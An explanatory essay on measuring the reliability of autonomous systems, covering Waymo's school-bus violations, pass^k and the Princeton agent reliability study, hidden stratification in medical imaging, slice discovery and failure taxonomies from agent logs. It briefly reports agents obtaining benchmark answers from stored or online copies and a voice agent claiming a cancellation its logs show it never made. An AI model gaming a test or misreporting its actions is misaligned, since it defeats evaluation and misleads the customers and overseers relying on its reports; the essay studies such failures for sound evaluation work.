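In December 2025, Waymo answered the school bus violations with its average record. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes a company statement that Waymo had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That is a real achievement, but very few of those crashes can have involved a stopped school bus, so the figure provides almost no evidence of how the cars behave near one. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, made a stronger claim in January 2026. Education Week reported him saying that the cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and that their safety around school buses was "superior to human drivers".

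Critics have reached the opposite conclusion about school buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record on these violations was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'.

Public figures can support either side. In autumn 2025 Waymo had about 1.5 violations a week in Austin. If the city accounted for 8% of the fleet's driving then, as it does in the total to June 2026, the cars drove about 160,000 miles a week there, which gives about 9 violations per million miles.

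One possible source for human drivers is an estimate of 39.3 million illegal school bus passes a year in the United States, which the trade magazine School Bus Fleet attributes to a 2025 survey. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. Another source is Austin, where the school district has reported thousands of violations in the 2025–26 school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to the magazine. We can assume that "thousands" means 3,000 over 30 weeks, and that the city's roughly one million residents drive as much as other Americans.

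| | Illegal passes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Waymo in Austin, autumn 2025 | about 9 |
| People, from the national survey | about 12 |
| People, from Austin's reports | about 0.5 |

Waymo was slightly better than human drivers by the national figure but well over ten times worse by the local one. The survey and the district may count violations differently, and drivers in Austin may meet fewer stopped buses per mile than drivers elsewhere. The local comparison is fairer because it involves the same buses, but it still measures violations per mile, including miles driven on freeways, on weekends and at night. Waymo's cars may also spend more of their time on streets with bus stops than human drivers do. Neither comparison is good enough to support or refute Peña's claim.

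The right test would compare violations per encounter for both kinds of driver on the same roads at the same hours. Waymo should be able to count its own encounters from its vehicle logs. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required the company to state how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, but Waymo's public safety data do not include that number. If Peña's "thousands" meant 5,000 encounters a week and 8% of them were in Austin, Waymo's cars there were passing illegally in about one encounter in 270. However, he did not say whether he was counting only stopped buses.

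The human rate would have to come from cameras on the buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that every bus in the district has several, and that the system automatically forwards footage of suspected violations. Researchers would also need the footage of drivers who stopped. They could take a random sample of bus stops and record whether each vehicle waited, counting only vehicles that were legally required to stop and had room to pass. A car stuck behind another stopped car should not count as a success, because it could not have passed the bus.

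The scene on 12 January can't replace such a sample. Four other vehicles went by while the Waymo car waited, which shows that people break this law too. But the NTSB chose the incident because a Waymo car had passed the bus, and its account doesn't give the number of other drivers who stopped. Waymo may already have some of the missing evidence, since its safety board reviewed human passing rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include those rates.

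In its second reply, in November 2026, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This is better evidence than the crash record because it concerns the rare situation itself. Austin's schools were open for about 20 weeks from the start of April to early November. At the previous autumn's rate, Waymo would have had about 30 violations there in that time, so a true count of zero would mean a very large improvement.

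Not every violation leads to a citation, though, because somebody has to record the pass, recognise it as illegal and issue a ticket. Waymo's internal monitoring detected the first event in the company's account of the fault, and that event led to no citation. The statement allows for a citation during March itself, so the incident of 25 March does not contradict it. NHTSA could settle much of this by publishing its incidents by month alongside the number of encounters.

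### Grounding the fleet or pausing at school hours

Even if Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers around school buses, taking them all off the road could do more harm than good. Waymo (2026) estimates that its fleet, which drives more than 4 million miles a week, prevents one crash causing serious injury or death every eight days. If people drove those miles instead, grounding the fleet for two months would lead to seven or eight more such crashes, so it would be justified only if the violations were very dangerous.

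But the Austin school district asked Waymo only to stop driving between 5:20 and 9:30 in the morning and between 3 and 7 in the afternoon until it had made more thorough software changes. Over five school days, that is about a quarter of the week's hours, in a city with about 8% of the fleet's miles. Waymo refused. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025).

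If Waymo spread its driving evenly over the week, the pause would have removed about 40,000 miles a week in Austin at its autumn 2025 mileage. Waymo reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles for its cars there, against 3.25 for human drivers. By a rough estimate, having people drive those miles instead would have added one injury crash about every nine weeks and one serious crash in nearly three years. Over the same nine weeks, the pause would have prevented about 14 illegal passes by Waymo cars.

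Whether that is a good exchange depends on how dangerous each pass is and how much weight is given to children who have no say in the risk. It also depends on how often the replacement drivers would pass buses illegally themselves, which is unknown. They would do so about four times in nine weeks at the national survey's rate, but hardly ever at Austin's. The actual number of extra crashes could be higher if Waymo is busiest at rush hour, or lower if some passengers took a bus or put off their trip.

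The average benefit is therefore a strong argument against taking the fleet off the road and a much weaker one against the pause. NHTSA recall records show that Waymo restricted freeway driving in 2026 while it investigated a fault around construction zones, and began returning to freeways on 25 June after updating the software. That restriction let cars use other streets, while the district's request would have suspended service for part of the day. Waymo could have tried something in between, such as avoiding streets with active bus stops.

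In late November 2025, Waymo had just finished a repair aimed at a known cause and could reasonably expect the violations to end. By late January, when the district repeated its request, new violations had shown that the repair was not enough. A pause in Austin was then easier to justify, at least until Waymo could show from its encounters with buses that its cars waited reliably.

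## Concentrated and scattered failures

The Austin school district could ask Waymo for a pause limited to certain hours because the failures it wanted to prevent all happened in one recognisable situation. Other failures follow no such pattern, and a success rate does not distinguish between the two. Failures are concentrated if the agent fails on the same cases every time, and scattered if it can fail on any case but doesn't always. An agent that solves 90% of its cases might always fail on the same tenth, such as refunds for orders paid with two cards, or it might fail one time in ten on every case. A breakdown by case type will expose concentrated failures if the types are well chosen, but an agent with purely scattered failures will score about 90% on every type.

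The measure pass^k separates the two agents. It is the share of cases that an agent solves in all of k attempts. If an agent has a chance p of solving a case in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the case k times running is pᵏ. Averaging this over all cases gives pass^k. For k = 8:

concentrated failures: 0.9 × 1⁸ + 0.1 × 0⁸ = 90%

scattered failures: 0.9⁸ = 43%

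Any other pattern with the same 90% average falls between these figures. The similarly named pass@k counts a case as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. This metric suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works, but a customer usually gets one attempt.

Both agents fail one customer in ten, so a pass^8 of 43% doesn't mean that an agent fails 57% of customers. The agents differ in what the company can do about these failures.

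### Which failures people can take over

If the agent always fails on refunds for orders paid with two cards, the company can send those refunds to staff, and the agent will solve everything it keeps. When failures are scattered, sending any tenth of the cases to staff leaves a 10% failure rate on the rest, so the company would have to send every case to staff to get rid of the failures. Even when failures are concentrated, the company has to recognise the failing cases when they arrive, and an agent can fail the same cases every time for reasons that nobody notices until afterwards.

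Repetition helps more with scattered failures than with concentrated ones. If an agent decides three times whether a refund is due and goes with the majority, its success rate rises from 90% to 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%, provided the errors are independent. This works for a decision that the agent can make several times before acting, but not for the payment itself. Voting doesn't help with concentrated failures, because all three answers are wrong. Similarly, a customer who tries again has a 90% chance of success if failures are scattered, but if they are concentrated on customers with two cards, such a customer will never get her refund from the agent.

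### Repeated runs and τ-bench

An agent with a 90% success rate fails about ten of 100 test cases when each is run once, whether its failures are concentrated in a few cases or scattered across all of them. Running each case five times shows the difference. If the failures are concentrated, the agent passes 90 cases every time and fails the other ten every time. If the failures are scattered, it passes about 59 cases every time, fails 33 once and 8 more than once, and almost never fails a case all five times. To estimate pass^k from n runs of a case with c successes, evaluators calculate the share of possible sets of k runs that contain no failure, C(c, k) / C(n, k). A case with four successes in five runs contributes 6/10 to pass^2.

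Evaluators can't repeat a conversation with a real customer, who would remember the first one, so they need a simulation they can reset. Shunyu Yao and colleagues released one called τ-bench in 2024, along with the pass^k measure. A language model plays a customer with a history and a goal. The agent talks to this customer, follows a written company policy, and uses software tools to look up and change records for an airline or an online shop. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. This check would catch an agent that told a fraud victim it had closed an account when the account was still open, even if she was grateful for the help.

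According to The Working Prototype's *Build for reliability*, the best early agents succeeded in all eight runs on fewer than 25% of τ-bench's retail tasks. Many leaderboards still publish only averages. On 20 November 2026, OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, which covers a successor to τ-bench, ranked GPT-5.1 first on airline tasks with 80.0%. Readers can't tell from that average whether the 20% of failures came from the same tasks each time.

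### The Princeton study

The most detailed public comparison of repeated runs is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026). They tested agents on τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The 24 February version covered 14 models, and the final version covers 15.

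The researchers ran each task five times. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Outcomes still varied, because rounding errors and the load on the provider's servers can change a model's output. Companies that use a higher temperature may see more scattered failures.

The study scores three qualities from 0 to 1 and averages them into an overall reliability score. (It reports safety separately, so that averaging does not hide rare severe violations.)

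Consistency combines three equally weighted parts: whether the agent gets the same outcome each time, whether it takes similar actions, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. Each task's outcome score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Over many runs, the agent with concentrated failures would score 1 on outcomes, and the one with scattered failures would score 0.8² = 0.64.

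The February version had an error in this formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. The researchers corrected it after four readers independently noticed. The 30% to 75% range for outcome consistency that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *New Paper* predates the correction. The old formula gave the share of tasks on which all runs agreed, so the range is still informative if read that way. Princeton's *Methodology* page gives the old formula.

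An agent's robustness is the share of its normal success rate that it keeps when something changes. Most agents coped well with technical faults, but the test was mild. The researchers introduced faults into 20% of tool calls, and their published pseudocode retries each faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about a tenth of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would reach the agent, or about 2% of all calls.

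Rewording the request made more difference. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task with the typos, abbreviations and fragments that real customers use. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 84% of its normal success rate on the airline tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept all of it. An agent that handles this kind of writing poorly may fail the same people repeatedly, whatever they ask about, and a breakdown by type of request would not show it.

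### What the repeated runs found

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, includes models released up to May 2026. The table gives airline results from the dashboard's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and from its *Provider* page for Google. The number of tasks with mixed results is calculated from the published scores.

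| Model and release | Success rate | Mixed results (of 26 tasks) | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 7 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 71.8% | 10 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 59.0% | 8 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 6 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
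| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 82.1% | 6 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 5 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 80.8% | 4 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

These airline scores seem to come from three runs per task, not the five the paper describes. GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 attempts, which is three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes in 130 gives 79.5%. With three runs, a task scores 1/9 for outcome consistency if its results are mixed and 1 if they are all the same. GPT-5.5's published consistency score of 0.829 therefore means that 5 of the 26 tasks had mixed results, since (21 + 5/9) / 26 = 0.829.

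GPT-5.5 had mixed results on 5 tasks. Purely scattered failures would have produced about 13 such tasks and purely concentrated failures none, which suggests a mixture in which the tasks differ a lot in difficulty. The scores imply that GPT-5.5 passed 18 or 19 tasks every time and failed 2 or 3 every time.

GPT-5.2 failed 7 or 8 tasks every time and had mixed results on 6. Most of the improvement in GPT-5.5 therefore came from tasks that GPT-5.2 always failed, while the number of tasks with mixed results barely changed. The failures that remain after such an improvement are harder to route to staff. Google's models don't show the same pattern, as the number of tasks with mixed results fell from 10 to 6 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

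Three runs are too few to be sure that an agent always fails a task. An agent with a 30% chance of success will still fail all three about a third of the time. A wrong answer key also looks like a concentrated failure. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, which is why the study uses only 26. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate was 52.8% on the original set and 71.8% on the remaining 26. Someone should therefore read the tasks that an agent always fails before blaming the agent.

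### Whether the agent's confidence singles out its failures

A company could still have people handle scattered failures if the agent could identify the cases it was likely to get wrong. To test this, the researchers asked each agent after every task to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that its solution was correct.

An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it solves 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate across bands of tasks grouped by confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every success received higher confidence than every failure.

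An agent can be well calibrated without its confidence distinguishing failures from successes, and vice versa. An agent that solves 90% of cases and reports 90% confidence on each of them is perfectly calibrated, but a company can't use that confidence to choose which cases to hand over. If the agent instead reports 60% on every success and 50% on every failure, it is poorly calibrated, but the company could catch every failure by handing over all the cases at 50%.

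The table shows better calibration in newer models, but on the airline tasks much of the gain may simply reflect higher success rates. The paper finds severe overconfidence across agents on τ-bench. If the agents were overconfident at every confidence level, the scores imply that average confidence was about 88% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for GPT-5.5. Confidence would then have hardly changed between the two models, while the success rate rose from 60% to 80%, narrowing the gap between them.

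Discrimination matters more for routing, and progress on it is uneven. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 reached 0.72, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.52, close to guessing. These figures are imprecise, since GPT-5.5 failed only 16 attempts. On GAIA, Google's scores fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for 3.5 Flash. Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether agents would do better if they kept only the tasks they were most confident about. On the airline tasks, most did no better than if they had dropped tasks at random, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had modest success.

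The study's agents gave their confidence scores after finishing the task, so even a useful score may come too late. A company would have to hold back a refund or cancellation until it had seen the score.

### Did reliability lag behind accuracy?

The study's main finding is that reliability improved much less than the success rate ("accuracy" in the study). From Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, the success rate on the airline tasks rose by 59 percentage points, while overall reliability rose from 0.70 to 0.89. On GAIA, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 76.2% of tasks, up from 52.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but reliability rose only from 0.78 to 0.82. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

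The airline comparison exaggerates the lag because the reliability score starts so high. Claude 3 Haiku failed four-fifths of its attempts, yet it scored 0.76 for outcome consistency, largely because it kept failing the same tasks. It scored 0.98 for robustness because disturbances could hardly reduce a success rate of 20%. Failures on the airline tasks fell by about 74% and the shortfall from perfect reliability fell by about 62%, so the lag is much smaller when measured by how much of the remaining gap closed. On GAIA, the lag is clear by either method. Between the two Gemini models, failures halved while the shortfall in reliability fell by less than a fifth.

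The reliability score also depends on accuracy more than Rabanser and colleagues intended, since they say they designed the metrics so that accuracy gains would not automatically raise reliability. Predictability makes up a third of the score and is calculated as 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. An agent that always reports 100% confidence therefore gets a predictability score equal to its success rate. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes close to this, with a predictability score of 0.82 and a success rate of 80.8%. Predictability accounts for more than four-fifths of the rise in reliability from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5. Without it, reliability would have risen even less, which supports the researchers' conclusion but makes their overall score hard to interpret.

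### Objections to the study

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy makes reliability irrelevant only when it is perfect or nearly so, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. They say current agents are far from that level. They think autonomous work with high stakes needs success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of failures stops mattering. For a service with 100,000 chats a month, that is between 100 failures and one. They acknowledge that a straight-line projection of their results would bring perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

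A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research papers, recommended accepting the February version but questioned its equal weighting of the metrics. The researchers reply that users can choose their own weights and should look at the individual scores. That is good advice for customer service, because getting the same outcome each time counts for only a ninth of the overall score, no more than using the same amount of time and money each time. The review also objected to relying on agents' self-reported confidence. The researchers respond that ordinary users of commercial models have no other practical method.

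The tests themselves are a more serious limit. With 26 airline tasks, one task is worth nearly 4 percentage points, so the table cannot rank the three newest models. A simulated customer may also be easier to deal with than a real one, who might leave halfway through or misremember an order number. The researchers used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark, and another might produce different failures. They also found that agents could get the correct GAIA answers from a stored file or online copies of the benchmark, and blocked both for the final version.

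Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* argues that agents do not fail erratically. Toloka, which sells data for training and testing AI, reports that the best model in its own benchmark reliably completed 52% of routine office tasks. It found that retries tended to repeat the same mistake and that models from rival companies often failed the same task in the same way. When GPT and Claude models failed tasks that they sometimes passed, their failing runs shared the same error about 74% of the time.

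If that holds more widely, some scattered failures are easier to fix than they look. An agent might cancel a ticket correctly in four runs out of five and skip checking the fare rules in the fifth. A company can't predict which customers this will affect, but it can have ordinary software check the fare rules before every cancellation.

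## Finding case types that nobody listed

A company can route refunds for two-card orders to its staff only after somebody notices that the agent fails on them. Stratified evaluation doesn't help anyone notice, because it scores only the case types that somebody has already listed. If "refund" is the finest label in the company's records, the two-card orders are averaged together with all the other refunds, and that average may look good.

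Researchers in medical imaging call this problem hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for unrecognised groups of cases within a labelled category. A "lung cancer" label, for example, covers tumours that look different on a scan. A model can score well on lung cancer overall and still miss one kind of tumour, and the test results won't show this if the test images carry only the broad label.

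### Lists, audits and clusters

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding hidden groups. The most direct was to have an expert write a fuller list of subtypes and label the test images accordingly. They did this for a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Its AUC was 0.994, which is the chance that it scores a random X-ray with a fracture higher than one without. The model caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures (in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of subtle ones. At these rates it missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them cervical, although cervical fractures were only 13% of the total.

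A list of case types can contain only what its author thought of, and new treatments or diseases can make it out of date. Another way to find case types is to read through the model's errors and look for a pattern. A radiologist did this for a model that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Patients with a drain are already being treated, but an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

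The radiologist then labelled the whole test set for drains. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. When it reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time if the X-ray showed a drain and 60% of the time if it didn't. The model had apparently learned to use the drain, a treatment, as a sign of the disease. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, the overall score mostly reflected patients who were already being treated and so needed the model least.

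This kind of audit depends on the auditor recognising the pattern, which is hard when a group of cases accounts for only a few errors. The researchers therefore also tried clustering, in which a program groups images by how the model represents them internally, and compared the groups' error rates. Among the pneumothorax cases, 84% of the images in a low-error group had drains, against 17% in a high-error group. A doctor looking through both groups would probably have noticed the difference.

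On a set of bone and joint X-rays, clustering missed a weakness that the expert's list had revealed. The model had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The disease made up 12% of the high-error group and 8% of the low-error group, a difference too small to attract attention. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this weakness was unlikely to matter in practice because the disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

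### A model that passed

A later study found no such weakness in a different model. Seah, Tang and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial product on 2,557 chest X-ray examinations labelled by three specialist radiologists (*Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, 2021). They split the cases by the presence of chest drains, fractures and air under the skin, and by whether the patient was upright. The AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for the more dangerous tension type.

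Performance was statistically non-inferior in every subgroup, with a drop in AUC of more than 0.05 counted as clinically significant. In the earlier model, the AUC for patients without drains was 0.10 below the overall figure. The new result is good evidence that developers can avoid hidden stratification, at least for weaknesses they know about. But the researchers chose the subgroups in advance, two years after the finding about drains, so the study can't rule out a weakness in a group they didn't think of. Harrison.ai also has an interest in the result and presents the study on its website as evidence for its products.

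*Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI for cancer pathology, reports that such failures often appear only when someone splits the results by tumour grade, specimen type or scanner. Because groups overlap, it is easy to blame the wrong one. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that models were more likely to miss abnormalities involving architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue, even after allowing for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities. Similarly, an agent might seem to fail older customers when the real cause is an old account format that many of them have.

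### How slice discovery works

A slice is a group of cases that share some feature, and slice discovery is the automated search for slices on which a model does badly. It begins by turning each case into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. A model trained to do this gives similar cases similar vectors, so two chats about missing parcels end up close together even if they share few words.

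A program then clusters the vectors. The simplest method, k-means, starts with k centres, assigns every case to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats until the groups settle. Clustering by content alone can put solved and failed cases in the same group, so most slice discovery methods add information about errors. One of them, PlaneSpot, reduces each image to two coordinates, x and y, and adds the model's confidence c in the correct answer. It then clusters the points

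(x, y, w × c)

The weight w controls how much the model's errors affect the grouping. When w is zero, the program groups images by content alone. When w is very large, it separates failures from successes regardless of what the images show. At values in between, it can find groups of images that look alike and that the model handles badly.

The next step is to describe each cluster in words. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automated this by representing pictures and text as vectors in the same space, so that a program can pick the phrase closest to a cluster. In other methods, a person writes the description.

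The description is still a hypothesis, which the company should test on new cases. Suppose the agent failed 30 of the 40 chats in a cluster, and the description is "refunds for orders paid with two cards". The company collects all such refunds from the next month, whether or not the agent solved them. If the agent fails 48 out of 400, or 12%, compared with 10% for all cases, the description is wrong or too broad. Perhaps the agent fails only when one of the cards has expired.

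### How often the search succeeds

Researchers usually test these methods by building a weakness into a model and checking whether the method finds it. Eyuboglu and colleagues did this in 1,235 settings with photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some of the slices were rare, some involved a misleading correlation like the one with chest drains, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found less than a quarter.

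Measuring false alarms is harder, because a group that matches no planted weakness may still be a real weakness. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) avoids this problem with synthetic images of coloured shapes. The researchers trained models to fail on chosen combinations of features and to be almost perfect on everything else, so they knew every weakness. They also planted weaknesses in models trained on real photographs, but there they could calculate only the share of planted weaknesses found.

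The last column of the table comes from an experiment in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), in which 15 computer science students looked at groups of photographs and described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then checked other photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

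| Method | Planted weaknesses found, synthetic images | False groups, synthetic images | Planted weaknesses found, real photos | People's descriptions correct, real photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% | not tested |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% | not tested |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% | 49% |
| Random errors | not tested | not tested | not tested | 35% |

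The low false-alarm rates come from unusually easy conditions, in which the models hardly ever failed outside the planted groups. The rates also exclude tests in which a method found no planted weakness. On real photographs, the methods found fewer than half of the weaknesses, even with a more lenient standard for a match. Every method was worse at finding narrow weaknesses than broad ones, which is discouraging for anyone looking for rare failures.

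About a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino's groups and about half of those based on PlaneSpot's were wrong. Only Domino was significantly better than a random selection of errors, but the difference between Domino and PlaneSpot could be due to chance. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups that the two methods produced.

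A group that looks convincing is no more likely than others to be real. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two methods' groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods look for errors. A program might collect twenty photographs of trains at night that the model missed and leave out hundreds that it recognised. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses and tests each one on all the cases that fit the description.

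Newer methods do better on standard tests. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) tested their method on four image collections, each with two known types of image that the model handles poorly. For each type, they examined the group that matched it best. On average, between 78% and 100% of the ten most typical images in that group were of the known type. But the method only works with models that first predict human-readable features, such as "blonde hair", and base their answers on them, which ordinary language-model agents don't do. The researchers judged groups that matched no known type only by looking at examples, so the share of false discoveries is still unknown.

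### Failure lists from agent logs

Agents leave more evidence than image models do. The log of a run, often called a trace, can contain every message, every use of a software tool and every result. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) audited 900 traces by hand, without preset categories, from three models doing office tasks with files and databases. Four patterns recurred. The agents acted before checking the facts, replaced missing items with plausible alternatives, got distracted by irrelevant data, or broke down under heavy loads. In customer service, the second pattern might lead an agent asked to cancel an order that doesn't exist to cancel a similar one instead. The models are now old, and auditing by hand is slow. Even a sample of 900 traces would include only about one example of a case type that makes up 0.1% of the work.

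Software can cover far more traces. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that turns each step of an agent's run into a vector and clusters the steps. A language model names each cluster after reading a small sample of its steps, which keeps the cost low enough to cover millions of them. But the sampling can hide rare failures. If 1% of the steps in a cluster are faulty and the language model reads 20, it has an 82% chance of seeing no faulty steps. Taxi's simplest version also assigns new steps to the nearest existing cluster, so a new kind of failure may end up under an old name. Dar warns that old categories can give an outdated view of new behaviour.

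*ProbeAgent* (2026) uses a stricter rule for descriptions. It accepts one only if a language model judges that it fits every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it. Otherwise, the group stays unresolved. This should prevent some of the vague descriptions that Johnson and colleagues encountered. But the rule compares failures only with other failures, so it doesn't show how often the agent fails on cases that fit the description.

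Other researchers build a failure taxonomy, an organised list of named failure types. A list made for one agent may not suit another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project whose early taxonomy left out the most common failures in its own traces, although public taxonomies covered related ones. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) had language models build separate taxonomies for six domains. On average, two of these taxonomies shared 14% of the types that appeared in either. Two lists of 20 types with that overlap would have about five in common. Some of this difference was inevitable because the method looks for failures specific to each domain.

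Before accepting a taxonomy, Cemri and colleagues have four language models apply it to new traces and require them to agree closely. The researchers acknowledge that this shows the categories are consistent but not that they are correct. If all four models mistake a polite wrong answer for a success, they will agree perfectly. The researchers therefore also compared the results with experts' labels on one set of traces. Agreement with the experts was 0.68 using the researchers' taxonomy and 0.52 using one written by hand, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

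A general list can still be a good starting point. When Cemri and colleagues gave a coding agent feedback based on its own taxonomy, the agent solved 70% of test tasks. It solved 68% with an existing general list and 60% with free-form criticism, so most of the gain came from having a list at all.

How common failures appear depends on whether they are counted by message, session or user. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) covers a business-analysis agent with 1,136 users. The same failures affected 3.6% of messages, 5.6% of sessions and 10.3% of users, and affected users had about two bad sessions each. If the failures had been spread randomly across sessions and every user had had about four sessions, roughly 20% of users would have encountered one. The failures were therefore somewhat concentrated in certain users, either because those users used the agent more or because they asked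 for things it could not do. Grouping failures by user can reveal this pattern when grouping by request does not.

The researchers also discovered an easy case type. Some reports came from users clicking suggested questions, for which the agent had stored answers. Only 0.2% of those reports failed to complete, against 7.9% for real requests, so including them would have made the average failure rate misleadingly low.

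### The 34% figure

A fixed set of metrics can miss a large share of an agent's failures, judging by one published figure. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that scores each step of an agent's work and was tested partly in a four-month pilot. The paper reports in an appendix that after the first month, 34% of a customer service agent's failures were "parameter hallucination" errors that the initial metrics had not captured. In these errors, the agent uses the right tool in the right format but enters a wrong value, such as another customer's order number.

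The 34% figure deserves little weight. It comes from one agent at one organisation, and the researchers don't give the number of failures behind it, so it could mean 17 out of 50 or 340 out of 1,000. In the main text, parameter hallucination instead accounts for 31% of execution failures in a different agent, which analyses data. Both statements may be true, or one may be a mix-up. The researchers also already knew about this kind of failure. They had built their taxonomy from 523 traces collected months before the pilot, and parameter errors were its most common category, at 22%. If the 34% is right, the initial metrics failed to measure a problem that the researchers had already named.

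Guo and colleagues provide better evidence from 150 test cases in which people had rated every step. Checking only the final answer found 41% of the 195 failing steps, while their system found 89%. Part of that gap was inevitable, because checking the final answer can't catch an earlier error that doesn't show up in it, and some of those errors may not have harmed customers. In another test, a change to a document-processing agent raised its average score by 2 percentage points but lowered its score on long documents by 11. The team noticed the drop only because it tested unusual cases separately.

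Their taxonomy covered 76% of failures when they applied it to outside agents, and the pilot teams added three subcategories in four months. A company that adopts someone else's list should therefore expect to extend it.

### What complaints and outsiders add

Even a complete log can leave out the fact that makes a case a failure, but failures are easier to detect when the agent's words and actions differ. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a voice agent told a caller it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but the log contained no cancellation. A conservative review found at least 27 such mismatches, involving 10 of the 11 agents. The caller would have no reason to complain until the wrong card arrived, but a company can catch these errors at once by comparing what the agent said with what its tools did.

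That comparison doesn't help when the tools return wrong information. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that relied on a customer profile service. When the service slowed down, it returned old or default values in the correct format, and the system approved some requests it should have refused. The logs showed no failures. In other systems, the warning signs included employees overriding decisions, users leaving and concerns from internal reviews. These examples show how failures stay hidden, but Pandey doesn't name the systems or report how often this happens. Some of the systems ranked content and were not agents in the sense used here.

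People can also judge a case by facts that the log doesn't contain. Guo and colleagues examined 156 steps on which their system and human reviewers disagreed, and in 31% of them the reviewers had used outside knowledge. An employee might know, for instance, that a warehouse had closed that morning, which made the delivery date the agent promised impossible.

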